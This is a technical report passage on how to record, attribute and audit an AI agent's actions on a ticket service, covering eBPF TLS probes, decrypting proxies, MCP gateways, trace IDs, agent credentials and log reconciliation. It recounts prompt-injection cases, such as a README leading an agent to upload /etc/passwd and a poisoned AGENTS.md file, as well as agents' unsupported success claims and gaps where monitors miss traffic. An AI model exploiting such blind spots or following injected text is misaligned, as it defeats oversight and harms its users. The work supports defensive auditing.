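Both mechanisms depend on the service's cooperation. The provider decides how much a provenance record contains, and Moreau and colleagues warn that the record may be wrong or may expose private information, such as when people work. A server may also return "not found" to conceal a record that exists. Pingback is a real instance of the two-worlds test. In the specification's example, the publisher answers a report with code 204 whether it then saves, publishes or ignores the report, so the sender cannot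 tell which happened.

### Have services adopted them?

Most of the evidence on adoption is more than ten years old, but it suggests very little use. PROV-AQ is a W3C Note, which has less formal standing than the Recommendations that define PROV. In March 2013, the working group was still discussing whether to keep pingback in the document or wait for practical experience, according to an email from Herman of the W3C.

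*PROV Implementation Report* (Huynh, Groth and Zednik, 2013) lists 66 implementations of PROV, but its surveys covered only the four Recommendations, so the total doesn't show how many support PROV-AQ. Of the 41 applications, frameworks and services in the list, 36 supported PROV's term for creating something, and only nine supported the term relevant to deletion, which describes something ceasing to exist.

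For *Walking into the Future with PROV Pingback* (2015), Lebo, West and McGuinness searched for PROV in public linked data, which is data published on the web in a common format for connecting it. In February 2014 they found 14 of PROV's 118 terms in a collection of 51 billion statements. One of them, *wasDerivedFrom*, occurred about 25 million times, mostly in links from two large databases to their sources. The term for an activity occurred 214 times. A separate catalogue listed 15 datasets that used PROV, nine of them from Lebo and colleagues.

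Provenance in general was more common than these figures suggest. In their account of PROV's design, Moreau and colleagues cite an estimate that about 35% of linked datasets gave some provenance, in any vocabulary. But most of this provenance describes where published data came from, not what a service did with its customers' requests.

Lebo and colleagues also applied pingback to OPeNDAP, a system that earth scientists use to download data such as satellite observations, and concluded that pingback had problems to solve before it could spread widely. *A Lightweight Provenance Pingback and Query Service for Web Publications* (De Nies, Meusel and colleagues, 2014) describes another implementation, which was meant to let authors and third parties supply provenance because most publishers have no incentive to do so. That can help with a web article, whose author knows how it came about, but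 only T has that information for the ticket.

PROV has since found users among organisations that depend on one another's records. Dublin Core, an organisation that maintains standards for describing data, lists its use in scientific workflow systems, government open data and life science projects. The ISO 23494 series builds on PROV to document biological samples as they pass between institutions. A laboratory has to know a sample's history before using it, and can refuse a sample that comes without a record of that history. T's customers rarely have that leverage, and T can sell its service without explaining what happens inside it.

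## What can be learned by reading the requests and responses?

The AI agent's request to delete its ticket is readable in two places that the employee's company controls. One is the agent's process on host A, before the TLS library encrypts the request. The other is a proxy, if the company installs one, that decrypts the agent's traffic and encrypts it again for the ticket service T. A recorder in either place can store `DELETE /tickets/4711` and T's reply, while the kernel's record of the same exchange shows only 402 bytes sent and 238 received.

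### Probes on the encryption library

Many programs leave encryption to a library such as OpenSSL. Such a program passes the text of a request to the library's function `SSL_write` and collects the text of the reply through `SSL_read`. A recorder can attach a probe to these functions with eBPF, the Linux facility that Agent-Warden uses, and copy the text. The recorder needs no encryption keys and no changes to the program.

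Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, use such probes mainly to read an AI agent's exchanges with its model. They want to compare the instructions in those exchanges with what the machine then did. Other probes record system calls that open files, start programs and make connections. AgentSight links the two streams with three signals:

- Process lineage: AgentSight traces each new process back to the agent and discards events from unrelated processes.
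- Time: it looks for system calls in a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after a model's reply.
- Arguments: it looks for file names, web addresses and commands from the reply in the arguments of later system calls.

In one test, Zheng and colleagues asked a coding agent to download and build a C project. The project's README directed the agent to a web page with a hidden instruction, which led the agent to send the file `/etc/passwd` to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, covering the attack from the page fetch to the upload. A second language model analyzed this trace, gave it a high attack score and flagged the actions as not fitting the agent's task. The paper presents this as a case study and doesn't report how often the second model raises false alarms.

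In the ticket example, lineage and timing could link the model's decision to delete the ticket to the `send` that followed, but argument matching could not, because `send` receives only ciphertext. To match arguments, a recorder would have to search for the ticket number in the text passed to `SSL_write`, which the same kind of probe can read. If the employee took ten seconds to approve the deletion, the `send` would also fall outside the time window.

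A probe on the shared OpenSSL library misses any program that doesn't use it. According to the current documentation for eunomia-bpf's *AgentSight*, Claude Code and Node.js contain their own copies of a TLS library. AgentSight can find those copies, but its probes can't trace the code editor Cursor. Even if they could capture Cursor's traffic, AgentSight would produce no model events, because Cursor sends its data in protobuf, a binary format that AgentSight's analysis doesn't interpret.

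*Connection Escrow* (2026) notes that programs written in Go also carry their own TLS code, so a probe on the shared TLS library would miss them. One such program is GitHub's `gh`, which coding agents often run as their last step. The agent in the ticket example runs under the system's Python, which normally uses the shared library, so a probe would probably work there.

### Labels that outlast the agent's process

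Suppose the AI agent writes a script that deletes old tickets, then schedules it to run every night. The system's scheduler, `cron`, starts the script hours later, outside the agent's process tree and after AgentSight's time window has closed.

Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLoupe*, deal with this delay by labelling each interaction with the model when a TLS probe captures it. AgentLoupe keeps the labels in the kernel and spreads them as follows:

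1. A child process inherits its parent's label.
2. A labelled process that writes to a file labels the file.
3. A process that opens or runs the file takes on the file's label.
4. A labelled process that connects or sends through a socket labels the socket, and a process that receives data through a labelled socket takes on its label.

These rules resemble those of Agent-Warden, but they cover sockets, and each label identifies a particular model interaction. An independent prompt starts a new label linked to the old one, which limits dependence explosion.

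Bao and colleagues tested a scheduled attack much like the nightly script. The agent wrote a script that opened a remote shell, and `cron` ran it later. AgentLoupe used its 165 log entries to link the resulting network connection to the interaction that had produced the script. In a second test, one session wrote a malicious instruction into `AGENTS.md`, a file of standing instructions for coding agents, and a later session followed it. AgentLoupe linked the two sessions through the file.

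Bao and colleagues argue from AgentSight's design that it would fail in both cases, but they leave a direct comparison on such cases to future work. They also have not measured how often the labels create false links or miss real ones.

They measured AgentSight's running time again on their own machine, using similar but not identical tasks. The table shows how much longer each task took with the tool than without it.

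| Task | AgentSight (Zheng and colleagues) | AgentSight (Bao and colleagues) | AgentLoupe without spreading labels | AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a repository | 3.4% | 4.5% | 1.7% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 4.9% | 2.5% | 3.1% | 8.0% |
| Compiling | 0.4% | 1.7% | −0.1% | 7.7% |
| Mean | 2.9% | 2.9% | 1.6% | 6.7% |

Zheng and colleagues ran each task three times per condition, and Bao and colleagues five times. The negative figure must be noise, so differences of a percentage point or two mean little. Spreading labels does seem to slow compilation, which makes many system calls and spends little time waiting for the model.

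AgentLoupe's labels would not reach T because they stay in tables in A's kernel, whereas Hi-Fi, the earlier recorder, writes its labels into packets. AgentLoupe also searches for keywords near the start of each message to classify text as a prompt, a response or a tool call, and stores the text it has classified. An ordinary request to T might not contain those keywords, so recording it with AgentLoupe could require an additional rule.

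### Proxies that decrypt and forward

A program accepts a TLS server only if an authority it trusts has signed the server's certificate. To read the AI agent's traffic, the company can add its own authority to A's trusted list. The proxy then presents a certificate in T's name, decrypts the request, records it, and forwards it over a second TLS connection to the real T. T's reply comes back the same way. Programs that use their own list of authorities, or accept only one particular certificate, will refuse the connection.

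*AgentBouncer* (2026) combines a proxy with control of system calls, so that a coding agent's programs can connect only to the proxy or to addresses on the same machine. The proxy turns each request into an operation (the HTTP method), a resource (the URL) and a body, and a policy determines whether the proxy forwards the request. A Go program that a library probe would miss still has to use the proxy to reach a remote service.

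A proxy receives the sender's address and port but not its process number. A recorder on A can match the address and port to a process. A probe on A already has the process number because it runs when the process calls the library.

*Connection Escrow* describes a gate that allows or blocks requests by their content while preserving end-to-end encryption between the agent and the server, without a proxy that decrypts the requests. In one test, an agent sent a GET request and then a POST request over the same connection. The gate released the first, classified the second as an attempt to leak data, and reset the connection while holding back the encrypted data. The server recorded only the GET. The agent received a full reply to its first request and a connection reset for its second. The reset could also have come from a network fault, so a record of the agent's errors would need the gate's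 verdict beside it to show why the second request failed.

### Turning messages into provenance

Readable requests and responses still have to be converted into the graph's vertices and edges. In their 2017 work on web services, Bates and colleagues did this with Network Provenance Functions, which are proxies between a service's own components, such as an application server and its database. Each proxy has a parser for the protocol it carries.

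For SQL, the usual language for database queries, the parser breaks each statement into a tree. It takes the kind of access from the root, and the tables and columns from the leaves. A SELECT statement produces a *used* edge for each column it returns, while INSERT and UPDATE statements produce *wasGeneratedBy* edges. Columns that appear only in a condition get an "implicit" edge, because they can leak information too. For example, a query for the names of employees who earn over a million reveals who has a high salary, even though it returns no salaries.

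The parser needs information that the statement may not contain. An asterisk in SQL means "all columns", so the proxy needs a description of the database to list them. It also has to replace temporary names with the real ones and unpack queries nested inside other queries. For SOAP, an older format for calling functions over a network, the proxy needs the service's file listing its valid functions and arguments. SOAP requires only that the message body be valid XML, so the message alone does not reliably show which part is the function's name.

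Bates and colleagues tested the SQL version with an online shop, an auction site and a wiki. It added 0.7 to 1 milliseconds to the average connection, an overhead of 9.3% to 11.6%. Most of the delay came from sending the results to the central recorder, while parsing took an average of 0.053 milliseconds per query. In the shop test, looking up everything that contributed to a server response took 1.23 milliseconds on average and 7 milliseconds in the worst case.

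The design assumes an operator who can place proxies between the service's components, which T's owner could do but the employee's company could not. T's owner would still need a more detailed version to trace a single ticket, because the SQL parser ignores numbers and text constants. The parser would record that a process changed the `tickets` table but omit the number 4711. The company can place a proxy only on its own side of the connection, where the messages use T's HTTP API. Bates and colleagues suggest parsers for such APIs but did not build one.

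### Gateways for AI agents

MCP makes part of the parsing easier. Every MCP call contains a tool name and structured arguments, so one parser can read calls to many services. An *MCP gateway* is a proxy that an AI agent's application treats as an MCP server, so the gateway can read the calls without imitating another server's certificate.

The open-source agentgateway, for example, handles MCP, model and ordinary HTTP traffic, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *agentgateway Joins AAIF as an Open Gateway for Agentic AI Infrastructure*. Its maker's page, *A Purpose-Built MCP Gateway for AI Agents*, states that the gateway logs which agent called which tool with what arguments. Sun (2026), in *Use agentgateway to Mediate MCP and LLM Traffic at Solo.io*, reports that the company uses it without modifying its agents or MCP servers.

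Even when requests share a common format, the effect of a call depends on the tool. The gateway in *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* uses three rules to decide whether a call may change data. For most MCP tools, it checks whether the tool is marked read-only. For requests to an HTTP API, it checks the HTTP method. For a tool that accepts whole commands for Amazon's cloud, it checks the operation named in the command. These rules can misclassify calls, since a tool may be marked incorrectly and some APIs use POST for searches that change nothing.

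Maxwell (2026), in *Epistemic Guard*, describes a proxy that produces a signed receipt for each call to a local MCP server. The receipt includes the arguments, a hash of the output and the time. The proxy signs it with a key that it keeps out of the agent's process, and it records one of four outcomes:

| What happened | Executed? | Succeeded? |
|---|---|---|
| The server returned a normal result | Yes | Yes |
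| The server returned a tool error | Yes | No |
| The server rejected the call before running it | No | No |
| The server crashed or closed during the call | Yes | No |

Maxwell tested ten calls of each type, and the receipts distinguished the successes and the early rejections from the other outcomes. The last row is a cautious guess because a server may crash before or after it acts. For example, if a local server for T crashed after forwarding the deletion, the receipt would show a failure even though the ticket was gone.

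The software also compares the agent's final message to the user with the receipts. In 60 live runs, it flagged 25 of 26 unsupported claims, but also 13 of 34 supported ones. The receipts cover every action only if the agent has no other way to act, such as through a shell or a built-in HTTP tool.

A gateway also has to choose when to write its record. If it writes after the call, a crash in between can leave an action unrecorded. *Janus* (Arslan, 2026) describes a proxy for MCP calls that holds an action until its decision to allow the action is safely stored. After a crash, that record shows that the proxy allowed the action but may not show whether the service received it. The proxy may therefore resend the action under the same identifier, which the service can use to recognise the repeat.

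Gateways that translate between protocols create another difficulty. Guan (2026) studied what happens in agentgateway when the operation the gateway processes differs from what the service behind it receives. If the gateway turns an MCP call into an HTTP request, its log of the MCP call may not match what T received, so a record of the outgoing request would be better evidence.

### Secrets and personal data in the record

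A recorder of plaintext stores a customer's complaint, the customer's name and usually the access token in the request's header, while a kernel recorder that stores ciphertext or no contents reveals little about the complaint. Anyone who copies a valid token may be able to act as the company's account at T. The eunomia-bpf documentation advises users to treat AgentSight's logs and databases as sensitive for this reason.

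A shared proxy gathers such data from many users. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) examines routers that pass AI agents' requests to model providers, and notes that the router holds the full text of every prompt, response, tool input and tool output during the request. AgentSight and AgentLoupe send their traces to a language model for analysis. If another company runs that model, that company also receives the data.

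A recorder can remove access tokens and store hashes instead of contents. The gateway in *Governed MCP* (2026) logs the time, the agent, the tool's name, a hash of the arguments and the verdict. An investigator who suspects that the agent deleted ticket 4711 can hash the suspected arguments and compare the result with the log. Hashing protects short values poorly, because a computer can quickly try all 10,000 four-digit ticket numbers. It also removes the text that an investigator would need to discover an unexpected action.

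### The ticket in the richer graph

Suppose a probe on A reads the three exchanges with T. The records might now look like this, with invented contents:

| Sent | Request | Contents | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:42:07.241 | `POST /tickets` | Customer's name and complaint | 201, with the address `/tickets/4711` |
| 10:42:09.803 | `PATCH /tickets/4711` | New priority: high | 200, with the updated ticket |
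| 10:42:12.371 | `DELETE /tickets/4711` | None | 204 |

PROV can represent each exchange as an activity and each version of the ticket as an entity. Version 1 *wasGeneratedBy* the POST exchange. The PATCH exchange *used* version 1, and version 2 *wasGeneratedBy* that exchange. The deletion adds a *wasInvalidatedBy* edge, which means that something ceased to exist.

A descendant query from `tickets.csv` can now reach ticket 4711 and its deletion. The contents also help with dependence explosion, because the kernel's graph shows only that any complaint in the file may have gone to T, while the text of the POST request shows which customer it was about. If the AI agent rewrote the complaint, an exact text search may fail, but the customer's name can still match.

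Reading the text also separates requests that share a connection, so four hundred deletions are recorded as four hundred requests. With HTTP/2, the recorder has to reassemble the frames and decompress their headers. The compression refers back to earlier headers on the same connection, so a probe that starts after the connection has opened may be unable to decode some requests.

The new edges rest on two kinds of evidence. The recorder observed the process passing the text of a DELETE request to the TLS library, but the claim that the ticket no longer exists comes from T's response. A recorder could keep the two apart by labeling each edge with its source, as ExecWeave does. If the model provider's servers had called T, the provider's reply would contain only its own report of both the request and the outcome.

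### What a reply proves

TLS gives A good reason to believe that a reply came from T, or from a company authorised to answer for T. But A can't prove this to anyone else, because TLS doesn't sign the reply. Both ends hold the keys that protect the data, so A could have written the reply itself. SNooPy's signed messages avoid this problem, but T would have to adopt such a system.

The HTTP standard, which the RFC Editor publishes, defines what the common replies mean:

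| Reply | What it states | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 200 OK | The request succeeded | What else T changed |
| 201 Created | T created one or more records | Whether they still exist |
| 202 Accepted | T accepted the request but has not completed it | Whether T will act on it |
| 204 No Content | T fulfilled the request and has nothing to add | Whether T erased the ticket or hid it |
| 504 Gateway Timeout | A proxy received no timely answer from the next server | Whether that server acted |
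| No reply | Nothing | Whether T received the request or acted on it |

A 200 response shows that T reported success, but a recorder on A cannot check that report against T's database. In most tasks, the alignment benchmark's gateway rejects any attempt to change data, but in a few it returns the response the real product would give after a successful change, without changing anything. A recorder on the agent's side would then store a success for an action that never took place. Maxwell likewise states that Epistemic Guard cannot detect servers that falsely report success. A non-malicious service rarely returns a false success on purpose, but a software fault could have the same result.

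The status code may also be too general to show what happened. Many services that use GraphQL, a query language for APIs, return 200 even when the response body reports an error. A request to update fifty tickets may succeed for only forty-eight of them. In both cases the recorder needs a parser for the particular API.

The standard calls 202 "intentionally noncommittal". T may put the deletion in a queue and later refuse it, and HTTP has no way to send a second status code for the same request. The reply should point the client to a page showing the job's progress. If the AI agent never fetches that page, A's record ends with "accepted".

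A timeout leaves at least three possibilities. The request may never have reached T, T may still be working on it, or T may have deleted the ticket but the reply was lost. A's record of the exchange can be the same in all three cases, so an error message in the agent's log does not show that the action failed.

Sending the request again is sometimes safe. Under the standard, DELETE is *idempotent*, meaning that several identical requests are meant to have the same effect as one. If the second attempt returns "not found", the first probably worked, although someone else may have deleted the ticket in the meantime. POST has no such guarantee, so repeating a request to create a ticket may create two. Under the standard, clients should not repeat such a request automatically unless they know that repeating it is safe or that T never applied the first one. After a timeout, the agent may not know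 the number of the ticket it created.

A proxy can resolve some of these cases because it has a separate connection to T. If the AI agent gives up after 30 seconds and T answers after 31, the proxy may record the 204 that the agent never received. If the proxy also receives no response, the company can query T for the ticket's current state or look for the deletion in T's records.

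## Can the service's own records fill the gap?

The ticket service T can record things that no recorder on host A can, such as whether its software erased a ticket's row or only hid it. T's records can fill much of the gap if T logs the action, lets its customers read the log, and identifies the AI agent separately from the employee. An investigator also has to match log entries to the agent's requests, which is easiest if T and host A recorded the same identifier.

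### An identifier inside the request

A *trace context* is an identifier that a program sends along with a request so that investigators can link records from different programs. W3C's *Trace Context* (2021) defines a standard format for HTTP. Its main part is a header called `traceparent`, with a value such as this:

`00-4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736-00f067aa0ba902b7-01`

| Field | Length | Meaning |
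|---|---|---|
| version | 2 characters | The version of the format, currently 00 |
| trace-id | 32 characters | The whole task, across all the programs that contribute to it |
| parent-id | 16 characters | This particular request, as the caller knows it |
| trace-flags | 2 characters | 01 means that the caller may have recorded the request |

In the ticket example, the AI agent's application would generate one trace-id for the employee's task and a new parent-id for each of the three requests to T. When T's web server handled the deletion, it would keep the trace-id but send its own parent-id with any request to T's mail server. The mail server's record would then list the web server's operation as its parent, and the web server's record would list the agent's request as its parent.

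Hi-Fi's packet labels work on a similar principle, but a trace context is part of the HTTP request, so it survives address translation, and a load balancer that decrypts the request can pass it on. But TLS encrypts the header, so A needs the application's log or a probe on the TLS library to record which identifier it sent.

Tracing systems often record only a sample of requests because engineers mainly use them to find slow or failing components. If T recorded one request in a hundred and chose each one independently, the chance of recording all three requests from the agent would be one in a million. The flag in the last field can help. For example, W3C describes an online service that records every request its customer has marked as recorded, so the customer can troubleshoot it. But the flag is only a recommendation, and T may ignore it when T is busy or does not trust the caller.

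### Trace context in MCP

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that develops formats and libraries for recording what programs do, uses the W3C headers for ordinary HTTP requests. An application and a local MCP server usually communicate through pipes, which have no HTTP headers, so the trace context goes into `_meta`, a field for additional information in each MCP message. Model Context Protocol (2026) lists this convention among the changes in the July 2026 version of the specification.

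The convention was in use before then, for example in the official C# library. According to Model Context Protocol's proposal for documenting it, keys in `_meta` normally begin with a domain name, but `traceparent` and two related keys are exceptions. If one developer wrote `traceparent` and another wrote `io.modelcontextprotocol.traceparent`, their records would not match.

Developers may use a library that supports tracing without recording any traces. According to Model Context Protocol's *Server Context*, the official Ruby library passes the values through unchanged and leaves the developer to connect them to a tracing system. The names of the other details in a trace may also change. Greptime (2026), a database company, reported in May that OpenTelemetry's conventions for AI models and MCP were still in development, with no public date for a stable version.

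If the AI agent calls T through an MCP server, the application puts the identifier in `_meta`, and the MCP server must copy it into the headers of its own HTTP request to T. If the server doesn't, the trace ends before it reaches T.

### Accepting or restarting a trace

The standard normally requires a service that receives a `traceparent` to send one with its own requests, but T can *restart* the trace with a new trace-id instead of continuing the one A started. One reason is privacy, since a service that receives several requests with the same trace-id can tell that they belong to one task and may guess something about the caller. W3C considers this risk more theoretical than practical and asks vendors to keep restarts rare. For example, it suggests restarting only for authentication requests that come from or go to external services.

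Security is a stronger reason. If a public API continues every trace flagged for recording, an outsider can overload the application with tracing work or run up the service's bill with its tracing provider. An outsider can also send many requests with the same trace-id, which makes the records unusable. W3C recommends safeguards such as limiting recording or treating logged-in callers differently.

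Some services will discard the header. Honeycomb's *Trace Propagation and Public API Endpoints in .NET* shows developers how to ignore all incoming trace data, and calls this the easiest solution for a service with only public endpoints. Support varies among Google Cloud products, and its load balancers and message service Pub/Sub are among those known to take part in tracing. There seems to be no count of how many services keep their customers' trace-ids.

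T could also start its own trace and store A's trace-id with it as a reference, which OpenTelemetry calls a span link. That would protect T's tracing system and still let an investigator match the records. Whichever method T chose, its customers would need access to the resulting records. The W3C standard defines the headers but doesn't require T to keep any records or show them to anyone, and services usually keep traces for their own engineers.

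### Request IDs and idempotency keys

Many services return a *request ID*, an identifier that the service assigns to each request. GitHub sends one in the `X-GitHub-Request-Id` reply header, and Amazon's cloud service, AWS, writes its request IDs into the customer's audit log. If A's recorder stores the reply, an investigator can look up its ID in the log. But a request ID arrives only with the reply, so the investigator won't have it after a timeout, when it would be most useful.

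An *idempotency key* avoids this problem because the client creates it before sending the request. The service stores the key with the outcome. If a second request arrives with the same key, the service returns the stored outcome instead of repeating the action. The payment company Stripe, for example, accepts such keys in an `Idempotency-Key` header. If T did the same, the AI agent could safely retry a request to create a ticket after a timeout, and would receive the number of the original ticket.

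| Identifier | Who creates it | What it identifies | Does A have it if no reply arrives? |
|---|---|---|---|
| trace-id | The client | A whole task | Yes |
| Request ID | The service | One attempt | No |
| Idempotency key | The client | One intended action | Yes |

An AI agent can easily duplicate an operation even when requests carry idempotency keys. If the HTTP library repeats a failed request, it can reuse the key. But if the library reports an error and the model makes a second tool call, that call may get a new key, and T will create a second ticket. The application therefore has to recognise that both calls are attempts at the same operation.

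MCP's own request IDs can't replace an idempotency key. Under the July 2026 version, a client whose response stream breaks must resend the request with a new request ID. A server that relied only on these IDs would treat the two attempts as separate actions.

### Why a shared token destroys attribution

The service accepts an API token from anyone who presents it. If the employee gives their personal token to the AI agent, T's log will list the employee as the author of everything the agent does with it. The log entry for a deleted ticket will be the same whether the agent chose to delete it or the employee ran a script that did.

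Other details in the log are weak substitutes. The agent runs on the employee's computer, so its requests come from the same IP address as the employee's. Many services also log the name the client software reports, but the client can report any name. An agent that controls the employee's browser also shares the browser's login.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a constructed example. A firm's AI agent emails documents, and every external email has to pass through the firm's mail gateway. The gateway's log contains four emails with attachments from the agent's account, but the agent's own log, which has a valid signature, contains three. The agent may have sent the fourth email by another route, its log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. Zhao concludes that nobody can say who sent the email without another record that identifies the sender,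 such as an identifier that the gateway stored for the sending program.

### Separate identities for AI agents

The most direct remedy is to give the AI agent its own credential. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, describes how to do this with existing standards. The main one is OAuth, the system behind most "allow this app to access your account" pages. The draft requires each agent to have exactly one identifier. The agent proves that it is entitled to use that identifier with a credential that has a cryptographic key.

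For the ticket example, the procedure would work as follows:

1. The employee logs in to an authorization server that T trusts and approves the access that the agent has requested.
2. The server sends a short code to the agent's application.
3. The application proves its own identity with its credential and exchanges the code for an access token.
4. The token names the agent in a field called `client_id` and the employee in a field called `sub`.
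5. The application sends the token with each request, and T checks both names before it acts.

T could then log that the agent deleted the ticket on the employee's behalf. If the employee deleted a ticket without the agent, the entry would name a different client.

Kasselman and colleagues call fixed API keys an "antipattern" for agents because they carry no identity, usually stay valid for a long time and work for anyone who copies them. They prefer short-lived credentials and forbid giving any credentials to the language model itself, since malicious text in a web page or document might cause the model to reveal them. If a thief then used the credentials, the thief's actions would appear in T's log as the agent's.

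The draft also lists the minimum contents of an audit record:

- the agent's identifier
- the person or system it acted for, if any
- the resource or tool
- the requested action and whether the system allowed it
- the time and an identifier for matching related records
- any risk assessment that influenced the decision
- any withdrawal of access, and its cause

Zhao points out that the list leaves out the arguments that determine an action's effect, such as an email's recipient. A record could meet the minimum by stating that the agent deleted a ticket, without giving the ticket's number.

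These are proposals, and no service has to follow them. An IETF working group adopted the draft and in September 2026 replaced Kasselman and colleagues' text with its own version, which is still unfinished. The draft's six authors include employees of AWS, OpenAI and the identity company Okta, which makes wide adoption more plausible.

A separate identity for each product may still be too coarse. If the employee has three sessions of the same AI agent open, a `client_id` that stands for the product cannot show which session deleted the ticket. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) addresses platforms that host many agents for each customer. Each agent receives its own tokens and an identifier that the platform never reassigns. If identifiers were reused, an investigator reading an old log might blame a new agent for the actions of one that no longer exists.

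Logs can also omit delegation. In an example from Nian and colleagues, one agent hands a task to a second agent, which then calls an outside API, and the log records only the second agent. Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, argue that existing audit systems often record isolated events without showing who delegated what to whom. They propose linking the user's intent, the delegation, the authorization and the action. T's log could contain at most part of that chain, because the early links lie inside the customer's systems.

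### What service audit logs contain

A *service audit log* is a service's record of actions on its customers' accounts. Four large services illustrate how much these logs differ. The details are from 2025, and vendors often change them.

| Log | Main contents | Does it include reads? | Retention and plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub's organisation audit log | Changes to settings, members and access, plus Git operations on the Enterprise Cloud plan | Copying or fetching a repository counts as a Git operation | 180 days, but 7 days for Git operations |
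| AWS CloudTrail | Operations that manage cloud resources | Reads of stored files only if the customer turns on "data events" | 90 days, or longer if the customer stores a copy |
| Microsoft 365's Purview Audit | Actions by users and administrators | Yes, including opening a file | 180 days, or a year for the main services on a higher plan |
| Slack's audit logs | Sign-ins, file activity and changes to channels and settings, but not message text | File downloads | Enterprise plans only |

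A service's default logging settings can omit the actions an investigator cares about. When an AI agent deletes a file from AWS storage, CloudTrail records the deletion only if the customer had already turned on data events.

The logs also arrive late. CloudTrail usually delivers entries within about five minutes, while Microsoft's main services typically take 60 to 90 minutes. An investigator who checks the log right after an incident may wrongly conclude that nothing happened. Expired entries can lead to the same mistake, so an investigator should first confirm that the log covers the period in question.

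Microsoft logs conversations with its own assistant, Copilot, under a separate record type. An outside AI agent generally appears in these logs under whatever account, role or token it used, so how well the logs identify the agent depends mostly on how the customer set up the agent's access.

### A log that missed an AI system's reads

A service's log can omit actions by the service's own AI system, as happened with Microsoft's Copilot. In August 2025, Zack Korman, the chief technology officer of the security firm Pistachio, reported that Copilot could summarise a file without the access appearing in the audit log. The user only had to ask Copilot not to link to the file. Korman had told Microsoft in July, and Microsoft fixed the problem in August but decided not to notify customers.

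An employee planning to leave with confidential material could have used this gap to read documents without creating the usual evidence. The gap could also have occurred by accident, since a user might want a summary without links for many reasons. Customers would have needed a second record of the same conversations to find the missing entries, because the entries still in the log could all be correct.

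Unlike the ticket example, which concerns changes, the case concerns reads. An unrecorded read is harder to detect than an unrecorded change because it leaves the file as it was, whereas someone may notice that a ticket has disappeared.

### Comparing two records in both directions

*Reconciliation* means comparing two independently kept records of the same actions in both directions and explaining each mismatch. Zhao takes the idea from financial auditing. Checking each action in A's record against T's log tests whether the recorded actions took place. Checking each entry in T's log against A's record tests whether A recorded everything.

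The comparison depends on the quality of the second record, for which Zhao sets two conditions. The people and software under examination must not control it, and relevant actions must have no way to bypass it. A mail gateway meets the second condition if the firm's network blocks every other route for email. T's log meets it for tickets if T records every change, whether it came through the API, the website, a bulk import or T's own staff. T's log covers only actions on T, so a company whose agent uses twelve services needs twelve logs, or one gateway that all the agent's traffic must pass through.

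Zhao proves that the second condition is necessary with an argument much like the one about two worlds with the same graph. For example, a reliable method could not confirm that the AI agent deleted only tickets the employee had approved if the agent could have deleted another ticket without approval and left no trace in any independent record.

This leads to three possible verdicts:

- *Contradicted*, if the records establish at least one violation.
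- *Supported*, if the records cover every relevant action and each one complies.
- *Undecidable*, in all other cases.

One bad deletion can therefore refute the claim, but good deletions can support it only with evidence that the record is complete. Even for a refutation, a missing approval shows that the deletion violated the policy only if the approval log is complete for the relevant period. In one of Zhao's examples, a firm loses an hour of its approval log while moving data to new storage. The correct verdict on an email sent in that hour is "undecidable", with the lost log reported as a separate problem.

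The proof relies on assumptions that real systems may not meet. It assumes that the independent record is accurate, which was not true of Microsoft's log, and that the agent's record may omit actions but never contains false ones. As Wong and Chen noted when they designed ExecWeave, an agent's trace can include a command that never ran. An investigator should therefore treat even two matching records as strong but not conclusive evidence.

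Zhao notes that Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to support automatic logging but does not specify which records would settle a given claim. For the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, this requirement applies from December 2, 2027.

### Fifty requests and fifty-two entries

Suppose a probe on A records 50 requests to change something at T during one working day. At 17:05 the company exports T's log, which lists 52 changes under the employee's account. An investigator uses request IDs to match 47 pairs. That leaves three requests in A's record and five entries in T's log. (All the details are invented.)

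The three requests that appear only in A's record are:

| Request | Further evidence | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Update at 09:14 | T replied with 403, meaning "forbidden" | T refused the request, and its log lists only successful changes |
| Create at 11:20 | A received no reply, and so no request ID | The idempotency key matches an entry in T's log |
| Delete at 16:58 | T replied with 204 | The entry had not reached the log by 17:05 and appears in a later export |

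The five entries that appear only in T's log are:

| Entry | Further evidence | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Created at 11:20 | The idempotency key came from A | This is the request that received no reply |
| Closed at 12:02 | The log names an automation rule | T's software closed the ticket after an update from the agent |
| Updated at 13:05 | The change came from a browser login | The employee made the change and confirms it |
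| Updated at 14:31 | The IP address belongs to the model provider | The agent used a tool that runs on the provider's servers |
| Deleted at 15:10 | The agent's API token, from an unfamiliar address | Unknown |

The request at 11:20 was already in both records, so the number of matched pairs rises to 48. The later export adds the deletion at 16:58, which brings the total to 49 pairs from 50 requests and 53 entries. One request and four entries remain unmatched, and four of these five have an explanation.

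Somebody may have copied the token and made the deletion at 15:10, or the employee may have made it from another computer. T's log can't distinguish these cases because it identifies only the token. If each machine had its own token, the entry would at least show which machine the token leaked from or which other computer the employee used. The company should cancel the token while it investigates.

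Comparing only the totals would have been misleading, because they differ by two although eight records initially had no match. If T's log had contained 50 entries, the totals would have agreed even if several actions were missing from each side.

T's log is independent evidence of the update at 14:31, which the host could not have observed. A sent T no request for the update, and A's provenance graph contains only an exchange with the model provider.

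Without request IDs, the investigator would have to match records by time, kind of action and ticket number. That would work for most tickets, but not if the agent updated the same ticket twice in the same second. ExecWeave's rule of not choosing between several candidates would be sensible here too.

### What a signed receipt adds

An ordinary log stays under T's control. T's staff could edit an entry, and the entry disappears when the retention period ends. The company can save a copy, but it can't prove to anyone else that the copy is genuine.

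A *signed receipt* is a statement about an action, with a digital signature that anyone can check. Suppose T returned a receipt for the deletion that contained the request, the ticket number, the agent's identifier, the outcome and the time. The company could keep it for as long as it liked. A court or an insurer could verify it without asking T, and T could not plausibly deny having issued it. The company could not have forged it, because only T has the signing key. A reply protected only by TLS does not rule out forgery by the company.

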